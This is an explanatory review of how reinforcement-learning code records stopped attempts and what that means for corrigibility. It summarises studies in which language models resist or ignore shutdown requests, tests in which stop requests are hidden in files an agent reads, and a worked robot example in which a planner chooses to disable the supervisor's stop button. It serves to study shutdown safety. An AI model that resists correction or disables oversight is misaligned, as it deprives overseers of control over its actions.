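This objective does not discourage attempts that never finish. In a test on programming problems, the share of attempts cut off before finishing approached 100%. Updating both the policy and the critic on every attempt led to repeated collapses in reward. The best results came from dropping the cut-off attempts from the policy's updates but keeping them in the critic's data.

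With that arrangement, the critic learns to predict low scores for unfinished attempts, which gives the model an incentive to finish. This incentive is useful when a length limit cuts the attempt off, but recording an overseer's stop as truncation is meant to remove it.

Results on ignoring attempts that were cut off are mixed. In *DAPO*, excluding them from the policy's updates raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. *DAPO* argues that giving them a low reward can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. *VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit on an arithmetic puzzle, where excluding them produced the longest answers. Designers of tool-using agents also disagree. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ignores attempts that exceed the turn limit, to avoid discouraging long exploration, whereas *Goal-Directed Search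 Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) gives them a reward of −1 if they contain no answer.

*SWE-Master* (2026), which trains a model to fix software, handles attempts differently depending on why they ended. Early in training, about 20% of attempts ran out of time, turns or tokens and scored 0, and training eventually collapsed. In about 24% of those attempts, the model had already fixed the problem but kept testing its work instead of submitting it. The training code now submits whatever the model has produced when time, turns or tokens run out, and gives half the usual reward if it works. It doesn't count attempts where the computer running the task fails to start, because the model didn't cause the failure.

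**Pausing and resuming.** If a stopped attempt can continue later, the code doesn't need to estimate its outcome. *APRIL* (2025) carries unfinished attempts over to later training steps, which raised tokens generated per second by about 22.5% on average. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) pauses them while the model updates and trains only on completed ones. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes the drawback that a resumed attempt may contain text from several versions of the model.

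Some systems stop slow attempts instead. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) stops an attempt once enough others in its group have finished, and excludes its partial text from the update. It also moves unfinished attempts from busy processors to idle ones. Together, the two measures cut the time spent generating attempts by 24–34%, with comparable or higher reward over 300 training steps. The reward result is reassuring about this rule, but an overseer wouldn't choose which attempts to stop by how many others had finished.

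**Learning from unfinished answers.** *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) comes closest to the rule for robots. It pauses answers every 8,000 tokens and updates the policy before they are complete. At the pause, it assumes that the next state is worth as much as the last one. With no reward yet and no discounting, the one-step surprise there is

0 + V(s) − V(s) = 0

so the cut itself counts neither for nor against the model. The method scored 62% on AIME 2024 and took about 60% less time than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance.

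Its critic learns only from finished answers. This works because paused answers resume and most eventually finish. If an overseer permanently stopped some answers, the critic would never learn from them, and its estimates would have the same bias that Zhou and colleagues describe.

### A monitor that stops failing attempts

The setup in *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is closer to oversight. An automatic monitor stops a model's attempts at maths problems when they seem to be failing, as indicated by a run of unlikely token choices combined with a low estimate from the critic. Li and colleagues record each stop as a terminal failure, with a reward of −1 and no bootstrapping. They cite Pardo and colleagues' work on time limits, but treat stops as terminal because they want the model to learn from them.

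The method scored 46.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 45.3% for ordinary PPO, and generated about 22% fewer tokens. Without the penalty, the score fell to 43.7%. Stopping the same share of attempts at random gave 42.4%. So the penalty helped, at least when the monitor was usually right. On average, the monitor wrongly stopped 2.7% of all attempts, which would have been correct if allowed to finish. Since it is meant to stop a quarter of attempts, roughly one stop in nine was a mistake.

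Li and colleagues changed how stops counted in training, but they measured only accuracy and length. None of the studies described here varied how training recorded stops and then tested whether the model accepted shutdown. Shutdown evaluations test finished models, whose training histories differ in many ways.

### Do language models accept being stopped?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a message that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

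Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt asked the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to shut down. Telling the models that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them also eliminated it.

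Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models in more varied situations. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and logged the model's next response. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the trusted operator. They tested seven models with six versions of the request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests.

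With the signature check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran the first two sets without the check. In a further test, they hid stop requests in files and data that the agent was reading, where the right response was to ignore them. The Terminal-Bench 2 results were:

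| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without check | Wrongly obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

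Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with nearly all genuine requests but also with most of the hidden ones, so a low rate in the second column isn't always a good sign. Fable 5 almost never obeyed hidden requests, but it often ignored genuine ones that it couldn't check. When it could check them, it complied with every genuine request on Terminal-Bench 2.

### Why some models carry on

Much of the apparent resistance is doubt about who sent the request. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, although few of those models used the signature check. The supposed sender's role may also matter. In the tests without the check, models ignored 0.9% to 3.1% of requests that mentioned a human overseer, but 21% to 31% of requests that gave a nearly exhausted token budget as the reason. The requests also differed in wording and urgency, so the comparison doesn't isolate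 the effect of the role.

Doubt doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. In the recordings of developers' sessions, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Some models gave other reasons, such as putting the task first or handing in work that was nearly complete. DeepSeek V4 Pro's non-compliance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 1.6% at the start of a recording to 6.1% at the end. The stated reasons are only a rough guide to the cause, and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench Verified gave none.

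Training could produce this tendency to rush to finish. If a model scores 0 whenever it runs out of tokens, training can reward it for hurrying when its budget is low. *SWE-Master* also shows its model the number of steps left. In one test, Kimi K3 responded to the token-budget request by writing that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. This is consistent with a habit learned from length limits, but nobody has tested that explanation, and the task instructions alone could have the same effect.

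Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who changed the training reward with shutdown in mind. They trained agents in gridworlds to have no preference between long and short episodes. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently within each length and to choose between lengths at random. Thorstad objects that if an indifferent agent can collect more coins by extending an episode from two steps to five, it does so only half of the time, however many coins it misses as a result.

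ShutdownMod has other limits. It measures one response to a request that has already arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would count as fully compliant. It also covers only goals given in the prompt. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and two AI judges gave the benchmark transcripts average probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.98 of being tests. The developers' sessions averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use.

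### An agent that can see the stop coming

All these models have learned what shutdown means, however their training code recorded stops. An agent that plans can work out that it won't finish its task if someone stops it. To do so, it needs only a goal and some understanding of how the world works, not a fear of being shut down or a training history in which stops reduced its reward.

The warehouse robot shows how planning can undo truncation. Suppose its critic has learned the intended values, 9 for room A and 10 for room B. The robot also has a model of the warehouse that includes the supervisor, who stops it after half of its working steps in B. In the model, the robot earns nothing after a stop. Before each move, the robot compares every possible sequence of the next few steps, scoring each by adding the predicted rewards to the critic's value for the final state.

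| Steps planned ahead | Best plan | Value of best plan | Value of pressing the button first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to B | 9 | 8.1 |
| 2 | Stay in A, go to B on the last step | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| 4 | Stay in A, go to B on the last step | 8.19 | 8.1 |
| 5 or more | Press the button | 8.1 | 8.1 |

A robot that plans two to four steps ahead puts off the trip to B until the end of its plan, where it uses the critic's value for all later steps. It makes a new plan after every step, so it never goes to B. If it plans five or more steps ahead, its best plan is to disable the supervisor's stops, even though the critic has no errors and the log records every stop as a truncation.

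The designer can prevent this by keeping stops out of the robot's model too. If the code cuts the recording correctly, a model trained only on the stored transitions won't contain any stops. That could work for a robot that learns everything from its own log. But a language model is also trained on text about off switches, managers and cancelled projects, and flags in the training log can't remove what it learned from that text.

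### The formal version

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, states the argument as part of a theorem about corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. The agent has an action OFF, which leads to a state that pays zero for ever. Let b be the agent's belief about the current state of the world and Q(b,a) the best total reward it can expect after action a. Then

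Q(b,OFF) = 0

so if any other action has a positive value, an agent that maximises expected reward won't choose OFF.

The theorem adds an action that lets the agent replace its rewards with larger ones, and harmful states that the reward function wrongly scores as good. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions for corrigibility in every world with these features.

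The step about shutdown assumes that the value after shutdown is zero. Recording a stop as termination makes the same assumption and has the same weakness when rewards are negative. If the agent's objective credited it at shutdown with the reward it would otherwise have earned, as utility indifference does, the two values would be equal. The theorem therefore applies to an agent that maximises the reward it will actually collect, such as the planning robot, and doesn't show that a critic trained with truncation must resist shutdown.

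Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to people first, keeping the switch usable second and the task last. Unlike truncation, this gives the agent a positive reason to wait for a person's decision and to protect the switch. The proof covers a one-round game and then longer ones, where it limits the chance of failure from errors in learning the objectives. Someone still has to define or train those objectives well enough for a real system.

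### Doubts about the argument

Thorstad questions how much such arguments show about catastrophes. Survival helps with many goals, but an agent may also have other goals that can count against resisting, such as respecting what people want. Showing that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe requires further assumptions about what they value and how strongly.

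If people urgently ask an agent to shut down, it should also take the request as evidence that carrying on is probably more harmful than it had thought. An agent that cares about the harm may then prefer to stop. Thorstad makes this point against a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that under certain conditions an agent prevents shutdown whenever it prefers the outcome in which it isn't shut down.

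In another argument, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that every goal that fits an agent's training is equally likely. In suitably constructed situations, most of those goals give the agent a reason to stay on. Thorstad replies that modern models apply what they have learned to similar cases, so a model that has learned to respect stop requests would probably respect an unfamiliar one. That depends on how many stop requests its training included, and Thorstad agrees that including many could improve safety.

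These doubts are mainly about catastrophes. Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations and expects the same of future systems unless there is substantial intervention. An agent that ignores a request to stop editing a file is already a practical problem, even if it causes no catastrophe.

Truncation also makes it harder to treat a stop as evidence, because it keeps stops from changing the critic's estimates. A planning agent that learned its values this way would have to learn from another source, such as its instructions, that a stop often means something is wrong.

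### Being stopped and agreeing to stop

The supervisor's button works whether or not the robot cooperates. In ShutdownMod, the agent has to act on a request, so training must also teach it to comply.

Suppose an agent is asked to stop when it has an 80% chance of completing a task with a reward of 1. If stopping scores 0, ignoring the request gives an expected reward 0.8 higher. In a GRPO group, stopping could earn the same advantage of −1 as a wrong answer, so training would discourage the agent from stopping when asked. Crediting the agent with 0.8 for stopping, as truncation would, removes that pressure but gives the agent no reason to prefer either choice.

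A bonus for stopping would get the agent to stop, but it would also give the agent a reason to provoke stop requests. A better option is to credit 0.8 for stopping and subtract a penalty from the reward if the agent carries on. An agent that obeys then neither gains nor loses from a request, so it has no reason to prevent or provoke one. An agent that expects to disobey would still gain by preventing requests, so the penalty has to make the agent obey early and reliably.

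The code also has to detect non-compliance. In the tests without the signature check, 77% of non-compliant responses contained no refusal or request for delay, and the agent went on with the task. A penalty triggered only by refusals would therefore miss most non-compliant responses.
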